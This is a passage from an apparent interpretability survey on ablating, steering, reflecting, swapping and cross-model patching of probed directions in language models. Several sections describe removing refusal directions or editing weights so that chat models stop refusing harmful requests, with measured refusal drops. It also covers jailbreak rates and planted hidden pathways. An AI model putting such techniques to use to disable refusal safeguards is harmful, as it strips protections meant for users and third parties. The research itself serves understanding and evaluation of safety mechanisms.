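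They compared a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next word, with the actual fall in that score when the head's output is replaced with its output on unrelated text. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the other components have made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the direct effect.

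Some of the repair occurred because a transformer divides the final activation by a measure of its size before producing its output. Removing a component usually makes the activation smaller, so the division leaves the remaining components larger than before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Other repair came from neurons that had been opposing the head. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

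Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second mechanism is the general one. They asked four chat models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the true-or-false signal in those neurons in steps, with λ = 1 for its normal value, 0 for a neutral value and −1 for the value from the opposite statement. Each later unit's contribution E to the answer followed a straight line,

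E(λ) = own + γλ,

where γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units that the signal could reach. In 52 of these it was negative, so the unit opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between.

On this account, the opposition is already present in the intact model, and the ablation releases it rather than switching it on. The base versions of the models responded in the same way, so the opposition didn't originate in chat training. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response, but Ahmad and colleagues swapped the signal for its opposite instead of deleting it, and a swap need not make the activation smaller. They studied one task with a one-word answer.

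These experiments ablated heads, layers and neurons, but the same reasoning applies to a probed direction. Removing it at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did, stops later layers from writing along it again, but they can still compensate along other directions. So even if the output survives the removal, the intact model's answer may still depend partly on the direction.

### Zero is an arbitrary value

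Direction ablation sets the coordinate along ŵ to zero, but zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose the coordinate averages −2 for harmful requests and −6 for harmless ones. The probe correctly ranks harmful requests higher, yet zero is above both averages. Ablation then gives every request a more harmful score than the typical harmful request, so refusals may stay the same or rise. On the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, ablation moves the average harmful request to λ = 2, twice its normal signal.

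Mean ablation sets the coordinate to its average m instead:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ − m)ŵ.

With equal numbers of both kinds of request, m is −4, halfway between the classes. The two versions differ by the same constant vector for every input, so a refitted probe performs equally well after either, and only the effect on the model can differ. The average has to come from prompts of both classes. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, mean ablation deletes only what varies across the reference prompts, so if all of them are harmful, the harm signal stays in place.

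Zeroing can also produce a large but misleading effect. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) zeroed the coordinate along the refusal direction in a recurrent chat model, and it answered a request about botnets with nonsense. When they instead set the coordinate to its average over harmless prompts, the model answered coherently and complied. Someone counting phrases such as "I'm sorry" would have scored both outputs as a loss of refusal.

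Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, estimated how much damage comes from the choice of replacement value. Any constant deletes the same information about the input, so they searched for the constant that did the least damage and attributed any extra loss under other constants to misleading the later layers. For the median attention head or feed-forward block in GPT-2 small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, the best constant caused 11 percent of the loss from zeroing and 33 percent of the loss from mean ablation. Mean ablation therefore reduces the problem without removing it. In the image networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), however, zeroing did significantly less damage than mean ablation.

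### When the direction came from another model

Suppose an auditor ablates a source model's harm direction in a fine-tuned successor and refusals don't change. This shows that the successor can refuse these prompts as before without that direction at this layer. It may still use harm information through another direction or a second copy.

Rotation alone is often too weak to explain why ablating the source direction fails to reduce refusals. If the later layers respond along the target's own difference of means, at an angle θ to the source's, the ablation removes a share cos²θ of the class gap that those layers receive. For the 35.1-degree rotation in distilled Llama, that share is 67 percent, which should usually reduce refusals unless the remaining third of the signal is enough to trigger them. For an 80-degree rotation, it is only 3 percent.

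Ablating the native direction as well helps explain why ablating the source direction has little effect. If ablating the native direction lowers refusals by 60 points and ablating the source direction lowers them by 2, the target still uses a signal of this kind but along a different direction. If neither has an effect, the auditor can check that activations vary along both directions, repeat the test with mean ablation and try earlier layers. If there is still no effect, only a full erasure fitted on the target can support the conclusion that the target doesn't use the property in linear form at that layer.

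A large effect is more conclusive if the output stays coherent and removing matched random directions does much less. It then shows that the target's behaviour depends on something along the transferred direction, though that may be length or topic instead of harm. The auditor can test this by measuring how the ablation changes the model's answers to harmless requests of different lengths and topics. If those answers also change, part of the effect on refusals probably comes from losing information unrelated to harm.

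## What does changing a property show that removing it does not?

When removing a property makes a model's output worse, the cause may be the missing information or a side effect of the removal. A counterfactual intervention gives the property a different value instead, which lets the experimenter make a more specific prediction. If a model uses a harm signal, changing it from "harmless" to "harmful" should make the model refuse. Random damage rarely produces the predicted output.

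The experimenter can add a vector to the activation, reflect the activation across the probe's boundary, swap in one component from another input, or copy activations from another model.

### Steering

Written as a formula, steering along a direction v with strength α is

h′ = h + αv.

Suppose harmful requests have the activation (1, 0.5) and harmless ones (−1, −0.5), so a probe can read harm perfectly from either coordinate. The later layers refuse when

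x₁ + 4·max(0, x₂ − 1) > 0.

The second term is zero for every ordinary request, because x₂ never exceeds 1. Adding 2 to a harmless request's x₂ gives (−1, 1.5), so the sum becomes −1 + 2 = 1 and the model refuses. Yet deleting x₂ never changes a decision, and neither does setting a harmless request's x₂ to 0.5, the value that harmful requests have. Steering tests whether a direction can change the output, and in this example it can, although the model doesn't rely on it.

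The push worked because it was twice as large as the natural difference between the classes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore tests steering vectors at the scale of the natural difference between matched prompts and compares them with other directions of the same length.

A successful steering vector doesn't identify the direction that caused the effect, either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adding any component the later layers don't use leaves the output unchanged. If the example had a third coordinate that the later layers didn't use, the vectors (0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 7) would have the same effect, although they are 74 degrees apart.

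Failed steering is also weak evidence that the information is missing. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a nonlinear probe scored above 0.7 on five families of factual concepts at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering there had no effect. The paper's explanation is that the directions separating the concepts did not line up with those that change the next word.

### Repairing wrong answers during training

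Steering can correct some of a model's mistakes. *Legible Failures* (2026) defines a "legible failure" as a wrong answer given while a linear probe can still recover the right one. Its prompts pair several entities with one-word tasks, add distracting text and then ask for one entity's task.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha applied a repair from that work to versions of Pythia saved during pretraining. Wherever the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, by half the activation's length. For comparison, they also pushed it towards the correct answer, their "oracle target", and in a random direction with a push of the same length.

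| Model | Training step | Wrong answers | Repaired: oracle target | Repaired: probe's target | Repaired: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| | 143,000 (end) | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| | 143,000 (end) | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

At step 8,000, the oracle push repaired 80 percent of the smaller model's errors, so the model already responded strongly to steering at that layer. The probe's push repaired only 19 percent. By the end of training, the oracle push repaired 89 percent and the probe's push repaired 64 percent.

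When the probe picks the correct answer, its push is identical to the oracle's, so the gap between them must come from errors where the probe picked a wrong answer. At step 8,000, the gap is 183 of 298 errors, so the probe picked wrongly in at least 61 percent of them. By the end, the gap is 67 of 271, or 25 percent. If pushes towards wrong answers seldom repaired errors, the probe must by then have picked the correct answer for most errors. Better choices by the probe would explain much of the improvement, but Ravulapalli and Chadha leave the cause open because they didn't have the individual choices and the steered layer differed between checkpoints.

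A count of repaired answers also leaves out the correct answers that the push makes wrong. Over all prompts at step 8,000, the probe's push lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 25.5 to 23.8 percent. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3 to 75.3 percent.

These counts don't show that the unmodified model uses the probe's direction. The random control shows that the push must point the right way, but such a large push may trigger computations that ordinary inputs don't, as in the two-coordinate example. The counts also come from prompts that the unmodified model answered wrongly. To show that the model uses the direction, an experimenter would have to remove it, or change it by a natural amount, on prompts that the model answers correctly.

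### Decoding the right answer from a model's errors

A legible failure does not prove that the model held the right answer and lost it before the output, as a counterexample from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final activation equal Z. The model gives label 0 a score of 0 and label 1 a score of Z − 2, then picks the higher score. Since Z − 2 is always negative, the model always picks label 0, which is wrong when Z = 1.

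The second score is −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when it is 1, and the model picks label 0 in both cases. Every error occurs when Z is 1, and a probe on the activation gives the right label in all of those cases. But adding 1.5 to the second score would also make every answer correct. The scores therefore still contain the label, and the errors come from how the model compares them.

A fairer test compares a probe on the activation with a probe on the model's scores for the candidate answers. On 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, the two probes' prediction errors differed by only 0.007, in favour of the scores (95 percent interval −0.179 to 0.162). The experiment had only 20 training examples per answer, so it could have missed a modest loss of information.

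### Reflecting an activation across the boundary

AlterRep changes a property's value without needing a second input. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, built it on INLP. They split the activation into the part that INLP would remove and the part it would keep, then reverse the first part instead of deleting it:

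h′ = h_kept − α·h_removed.

Suppose the probed direction is ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2, 1). The probe's score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the component along ŵ is (1.2, 1.6) and the rest is (0.8, −0.6). Reversing the component with α = 1 gives (−0.4, −2.2), the activation's mirror image across the probe's boundary, with a score of −2. With α = 4, the score is −8. Deleting the component gives a score of 0.

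Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The skater the officers love [is/are] happy". The verb lies outside the clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT uses this boundary, altering an activation to place the verb inside the clause should make the model favor "are", which agrees with "officers". They fitted eight directions with INLP and set α to 4. The training sentences were in the past tense so that the verbs would not show whether their subjects were singular or plural.

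In the 12-layer version of BERT, this change raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. The opposite change, which marked the verb more clearly as outside the clause, lowered that probability by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error. The probability started at only 8 percent, so it had little room to fall. On sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the opposite change lowered it by up to 16 points.

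The effects also appeared only where grammar predicts them. When both nouns were plural, or the sentence had no relative clause, the error probability didn't change significantly. Reflecting across random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. These checks make it unlikely that general damage to the model explains the effects.

Probes read the clause boundary accurately at every layer, but changing it had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. A probe fitted at the first or last layer would have been accurate without showing where the model uses the information. As with linear erasure, a null result from changing a property is harder to interpret than a positive one.

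### How well the interventions hit their target

Canby and colleagues compared removal and counterfactual methods on completeness and selectivity. They tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys [locks/lock] the door". The methods were meant to remove or change the number (singular or plural) of the subject ("boy") without affecting the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

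Completeness measures how close a separate validation probe's output is to the output a perfect intervention would produce. If the aim is to change singular to plural and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the aim is removal, the perfect output is a probability of 0.5 for each. A probability of 0.8 for "singular" is 0.3 away from that, and the largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the validation probe's output for the other property to the largest possible change.

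Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S:

R = 2CS/(C + S).

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and no completeness, so its reliability is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. The table shows the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
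|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear change of value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | nonlinear change of value | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal with few directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient-based methods train a nonlinear probe and then adjust the activation, within a fixed distance, until the probe predicts the new value. They were most reliable at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was best at layers 10 to 12.

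AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the gap in completeness must come from changing the value instead of removing it. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal produces activations unlike those of any real sentence. Changing a subject's number can give an ordinary phrase such as "The boys with the keys," but no English subject is neither singular nor plural. The validation probe was never trained on activations without number and may be inaccurate on them, so INLP's completeness of 0.33 may be partly due to measurement error. The model's later layers also receive these unfamiliar activations, which is another reason to distrust removal.

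Changing a property can also lower accuracy further than removing it can. Without information about the subject's number, BERT would choose the right verb form about half the time. At most settings, AlterRep reduced its accuracy from 98.6 percent to nearly zero, so BERT was choosing the verb that fitted the altered number. All of these figures come from one model, one task and two properties with two values each.

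### Swapping in the value from another input

An interchange intervention takes the new value from a real input, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose the size of the change. To give input B the value that input A has along a direction v of length one, the experimenter computes

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Suppose a harmful request A has the activation (3, 1), a harmless request B has (−1, 2), and v = (1, 0). The difference along v is 4, and adding it to B's activation gives (3, 2). If the model now refuses B, the swap succeeded. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

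Even when the swapped values come from real inputs, the resulting combination may be one that real inputs don't produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which the activations of a class fill a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and is centred at (0, 0), with one input at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first input with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. This is harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, but it may also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

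### Can a swap succeed through the wrong pathway?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network where this happens. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

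We now swap the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third number, from the input 5 into the input 1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their components along the direction differ by 4/√2, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1). This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as for the input 5. The swap succeeds although neither of the two numbers it changed carries the signal in ordinary use. Because the first number differs between the inputs, the swap also changes the second number, which is 0 for both inputs but affects the output.

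Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In each prompt, two people such as Mary and John go to a shop, John hands something over, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swaps along it change the output as intended. At one feed-forward layer, swapping along this direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the correct name. Swapping the layer's entire activation, which should have had an even larger effect, instead strengthened the preference by 8 percent.

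Makelov and colleagues test for the problem by removing the part of the direction that the next weights ignore and repeating the swap. The effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. For a direction in the residual stream, where people usually attach probes, it fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. Above 100 percent, the model prefers the wrong name on average. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to this problem.

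In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to the small network's third hidden number, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject a correct explanation.

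That result depends on the shortened direction keeping its length of 0.45. When it is rescaled to length one, as the swap formula requires, it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output, so the small network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the network's hidden layer would make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They still consider the distinction meaningful in real models, because such a rotation would have to mix different components.

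Wu and colleagues also dispute the GPT-2 evidence because the feed-forward swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they call a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so three components with effects of this size would together reliably change the answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests both positions by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off after a swap showed whether the swap had depended on them. In tests with pathways that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of the successful DAS swaps on prompts that required choosing "he" or "she" got most of their effect from the planted pathways. A successful swap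 therefore doesn't establish that a trained direction follows the model's usual route.

The problem was much rarer in unmodified models, where at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the activations' main directions of variation. With one main direction barred, 49 of the 154 successes on choosing singular or plural verbs looked suspicious. With 32 barred, only 2 of 55 did. Their check caught 80 to 94 percent of the cases in which planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 percent when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The check could therefore miss natural pathways of the second kind even if they were common.

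DAS trains its direction to change the output, which favors such shortcuts. A probe's direction is trained to classify, which does not favor them, but it may still contain parts that the model ignores. So for a probe's direction too, it is worth repeating a successful swap without those parts and comparing the result with a swap of the entire activation.

### Copying activations from one model into another

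Cross-model patching gives two models the same input and copies activations from one into the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used it to find out why Llama-7B got better at an unrelated task after fine-tuning on arithmetic. The prompts said which object was in each of seven boxes and ended with "Box F contains the", which the model had to complete. Llama-7B was right 66 percent of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right 82 percent of the time.

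Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in Llama that could do the task without the other heads. On their own in the fine-tuned models, Goat and FLoat, the same heads reached 73 and 72 percent accuracy, so they still accounted for most of the ability. The researchers then gave Goat and Llama the same prompt and replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama with those of the same heads in Goat. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position helped less. Copying from FLoat gave similar results.

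The copied outputs worked in Llama without any learned map, which suggests that fine-tuning had kept the two models' coordinates largely compatible. But copying a head's whole output changes everything that the head writes, so a successful copy shows which component carries the improvement without isolating a direction. To test a probed direction, the experimenter would copy only the component along it:

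h′_target = h_target + (ŵ·h_source − ŵ·h_target)ŵ.

If the source model's activation has a score of 3 along ŵ and the target's has a score of 1, copying the source's score into the target adds 2ŵ to the target's activation. If the two models give the same input similar scores, the copy changes almost nothing, so the result means little. This may happen when a transferred probe keeps its threshold as well as its AUC. Swapping scores between harmful and harmless inputs within the target model is then a stronger test of whether the output depends on ŵ.

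## Does a direction found in one model still change behaviour in another?

Whether a direction found in one model still changes behaviour in another depends on the property it represents. In Llama-3.1-8B, a truth direction from the base model steers the chat model as well as the chat model's own direction does, but a refusal direction from the same base model hardly affects the chat model's refusals. Some directions change behaviour only after the model is trained further.

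### Truth: the base direction still works

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested probing and steering for truth. It compared base Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and with a model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example requests with good answers.

The truth direction was the difference between a model's average activations on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on false ones. Du and colleagues computed it from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They used it as a probe to classify the test statements as true or false. They also steered with it, adding it to the activations to flip the model's own verdict, "TRUE" or "FALSE".

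They measured steering by D, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements that the steering should turn into "TRUE",

effect = (D after − D before) / (1 − D before).

If steering raises D from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.8 = 0.8, or 80 percent of the largest possible change. The table shows the results in the chat model.

| Test statements | Base probe's accuracy | Native probe's accuracy | Base direction's effect | Native direction's effect |
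|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 95.9% | 94.7% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Spanish translations | 98.9% | 95.2% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inventors | 92.2% | 88.7% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Animal classes | 96.5% | 98.8% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Chemical symbols | 95.1% | 96.2% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Scientific facts | 80.9% | 82.5% | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The base direction steered slightly better than the native one on five of the six sets. In the SFT model and the chat version of Mistral-7B, the effects of the two directions differed by at most 0.02. These small differences are unsurprising because the truth directions of the three Llama models had high cosine similarity, so the transferred base direction was nearly the same vector as the native one.

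The experiment shows that adding the direction can change the chat model's verdicts. It doesn't show that the model needs the direction, because Du and colleagues didn't test removing it. They also reported no comparison with random directions.

Du and colleagues got a related result by copying whole activations between models. They ran one model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and copied its activation at one layer and token into another model that was processing "The city of Seattle is in France". They then measured how far the second model's verdict moved towards "TRUE". Copying from the base model into a post-trained one almost always worked, but copying the other way often failed. They conclude that post-trained models can still use the base model's representations of facts but also have new ones that the base model can't use. Because the experiment replaced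 entire activations, it doesn't show which directions matter.

### Refusal: measuring the transferred share

Du and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method to find each model's refusal direction. They removed the direction at every layer while the model answered 100 harmful requests, and added it at one layer while the model answered 100 harmless ones. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

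The chat version of Llama refused 98 percent of the harmful requests. Removing its native direction reduced this to 1 percent, but removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95 percent. The *transferred share* expresses this as a fraction of the native direction's effect:

transferred share = (baseline − transferred) / (baseline − native).

Here baseline is the refusal rate without an intervention, and the other two terms are the rates after intervening with each direction. The share is (0.98 − 0.95)/(0.98 − 0.01) = 0.03/0.97, or about 3 percent. A share of 1 means the transferred direction works as well as the native one, and 0 means it has no effect. The formula also works when both interventions raise the rate, because both differences are negative. If the native direction has little effect, the denominator is small and the share is unreliable.

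The table shows the formula's results for all of Du and colleagues' refusal experiments. Each group of three numbers gives the refusal rates at baseline, with the native direction, and with the transferred direction.

| Target model | Transferred direction from | Removal, harmful requests | Share | Addition, harmless requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | base | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.95 | 3% | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.08 | 8% |
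| Llama-3.1-8B chat | SFT model | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.36 | 64% | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.98 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | base | 0.99 / 0.79 / 0.99 | 0% | 0.01 / 1.00 / 0.85 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat | base | 0.98 / 0.00 / 0.87 | 11% | 0.02 / 0.75 / 0.09 | 10% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | base | 0.85 / 0.04 / 0.13 | 89% | 0.03 / 0.68 / 0.27 | 37% |

The 3 percent for Llama is three requests out of 100, too few to distinguish from no effect. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to post-trained models. Their conclusion fits the results for Llama and Gemma, but not the removal test in the small Qwen model, where the base direction had 89 percent of the native direction's effect.

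Some of the difference in Llama may come from how Du and colleagues extracted the directions. They took the base direction from the fourth-last token of the prompt and the chat direction from the last one, and they formatted the prompts differently. But this can't explain all of the difference, because in Gemma both directions came from the same layer and the last token, and the removal share was still only 11 percent.

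Adding the base direction made the SFT version of Llama refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, but removing it left refusals of harmful requests at 99 percent. One reason could be that removal is more sensitive to rotation. If a direction is at an angle θ to the native one, removing it deletes only a share cos²θ of the gap between the classes, but adding it still moves the activation along the native direction by cos θ times the length of the push. With a cosine of 0.4, removing it deletes 16 percent of the gap, while adding it moves the activation along the native direction by 40 percent of the push. The push can also be larger than any natural difference.

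Removing even the native direction lowered the SFT model's refusals only from 99 to 79 percent, so the model evidently had other ways to refuse. We can therefore conclude little about the base direction from the 0 percent share. Du and colleagues suspect that the SFT model is unusually easy to push into refusing, and that the chat model's later training made it less so.

Du and colleagues do not report how accurately a base refusal probe classifies the chat model's activations, so their result doesn't show that a direction that was still readable lost its effect. Tsatsos's harmful-request probes transferred well between the same two Llama models, but those tests used different prompts, formatting and token positions.

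### How post-training shapes the refusal direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, extracted the refusal direction at each published training stage of OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and removed it from the model at that stage. The base model rarely refused, and removing its direction changed almost nothing. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model refused nearly all the harmful requests, and removing its direction reduced refusals. Removal had a much larger effect after the later stages, although the direction hardly changed. This agrees with Du and colleagues' results for Llama, where the SFT direction transferred to the chat model far better than the base direction did.

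Labunets proposes that the direction comes from the first word of the refusals used in training. Each token k in the vocabulary has an output vector w_k, and the model favours the tokens whose vectors best match its final activation. If the training answer begins with token r, the gradient of the error with respect to that activation is

(p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …) − w_r,

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to token k. Suppose the only two options are "Sure", with output vector (1, 0), and "I", with output vector (0, 1), and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.1. If the training answer is "I can't help with that", the gradient is (0.9, 0.1) − (0, 1) = (0.9, −0.9), so a training step pushes the activation along (−0.9, 0.9). Every harmful request whose training answer begins with "I" receives a similar push, and together these pushes could build up one shared direction.

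Labunets checked this by simulating training steps on the finished chat model. Steps towards a refusal moved the activations of harmful requests along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. At layer 7, the main axis of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so the account explains a good part of the direction but not all.

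The account also predicts that more varied refusals should be harder to remove with a single direction. Labunets fine-tuned the chat model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, varying the number of different opening words in the refusals from 1 to 16. When the models had reached similar refusal rates, removing one direction stopped fewer refusals in those trained on more varied openings.

The type of training matters too. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse in three ways:

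- ordinary supervised fine-tuning
- supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether each request is safe
- ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

In all three models, each training method turned the refusal direction away from the base model's and from the other methods' directions. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. Even so, their cosine was only 0.72 in Gemma's last layers, so by the cos² rule, removing one would delete about half of the gap along the other. Nguyen and colleagues trained ORPO on fewer, different prompts (11,179 instead of 20,000), so the data may explain some of the difference between ORPO and the other methods.

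The experiments steered each model only with its own direction. Even so, the effect varied widely. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding the direction at the layers where it was longest cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it at the layers with the largest causal effect in patching experiments cut the rate by only 5.8 points. In Llama models, steering damaged general ability. The SFT version's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5 percent to zero at the strongest setting.

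A model's native direction isn't always its most effective one. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, exchanged refusal directions among three variants of the chat model Llama-2-7B. One variant had undergone latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations to make its behaviour more robust. In all three models, removing this variant's direction reduced refusals more than removing any other direction, so its transferred share in the other two was above 1.

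### Steering built into the weights

An experimenter can also make steering permanent by editing a model's weights, then check whether the effect survives further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this with five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They edited the matrices that write to the residual stream so that these wrote little or nothing along the refusal direction, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 6 percent on average. They then either fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary instruction data, about 0.1 percent of it refusals, or used reinforcement learning with a model that scored the answers.

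Refusals rose again to 61 percent after the fine-tuning on instruction data but only to 7 percent after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues measure how much of the edit's effect remains with a ratio of the same form as the transferred share:

preservation = (original rate − rate after training) / (original rate − rate after the edit).

On average, 31 percent of the edit's effect on refusal remained after the fine-tuning and 98 percent after reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the share ranged from −4 percent for SOLAR-10.7B, which went back to refusing as often as before the edit, to 56 percent for Llama-3-8B. The same fine-tuning raised the refusal rate of unedited models only from 90 to 94 percent, so the rise in the edited models was a recovery from the edit. The two kinds of training used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves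 edits better in general.

The models regained their refusals after fine-tuning, which reversed at most 0.79 percent of the edit to their weights. The recovery of refusals did not correlate significantly with how strongly the matrices again wrote along the direction. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along that direction than along random ones, but mostly in ways that did not restore the old pattern. An auditor who only checked that the edit was still in the weights would have missed the return of refusals.

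Glass and colleagues suspect that the models now refuse through other pathways and that the original direction no longer controls refusal, but they did not steer along it again after training to test this.

Glass and colleagues also built in a direction for brevity, which shortened answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61. After fine-tuning, the average was 69. Three models kept the full effect, SOLAR lost all of it, and Qwen3-14B lost most of it. They think the outcome depends on how strongly the training data opposes the change. The instruction data contained refusals but few examples that rewarded long answers. They did not test this explanation directly by varying the share of opposing examples.

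### Directions that gain an effect

A direction can also start to influence behaviour only after fine-tuning. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. A reasoning model backtracks when it stops, often with the word "Wait", and tries a different approach.

They collected solutions the reasoning model had written and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran the base model on the same texts. To get the direction, they averaged the base model's activations at layer 10 over the tokens roughly 8 to 13 places before each backtrack, and subtracted its average activation over the texts in general.

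Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more often, as measured by the share of words in its output that were "wait" or "hmm". A direction taken from the reasoning model itself had a comparable effect, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction caused any backtracking in the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a signal that the base model already computed but did not use for backtracking.

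The effect was larger than that of several controls, including the average activation, random noise, and directions for deduction and for setting up a problem. Noise also raised the use of "Wait" somewhat, so reasoning models may generally tend to backtrack when something disturbs them. The direction had no significant positive projection onto the output vector for "wait", so it didn't just raise that word's score directly.

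The same direction is a poor probe. Activations had a positive component along it in many places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the component was absent. Steering with the direction worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that backtracking depends on a combination of several such signals. Their result comes from a single reasoning model, and they present it as an existence proof.

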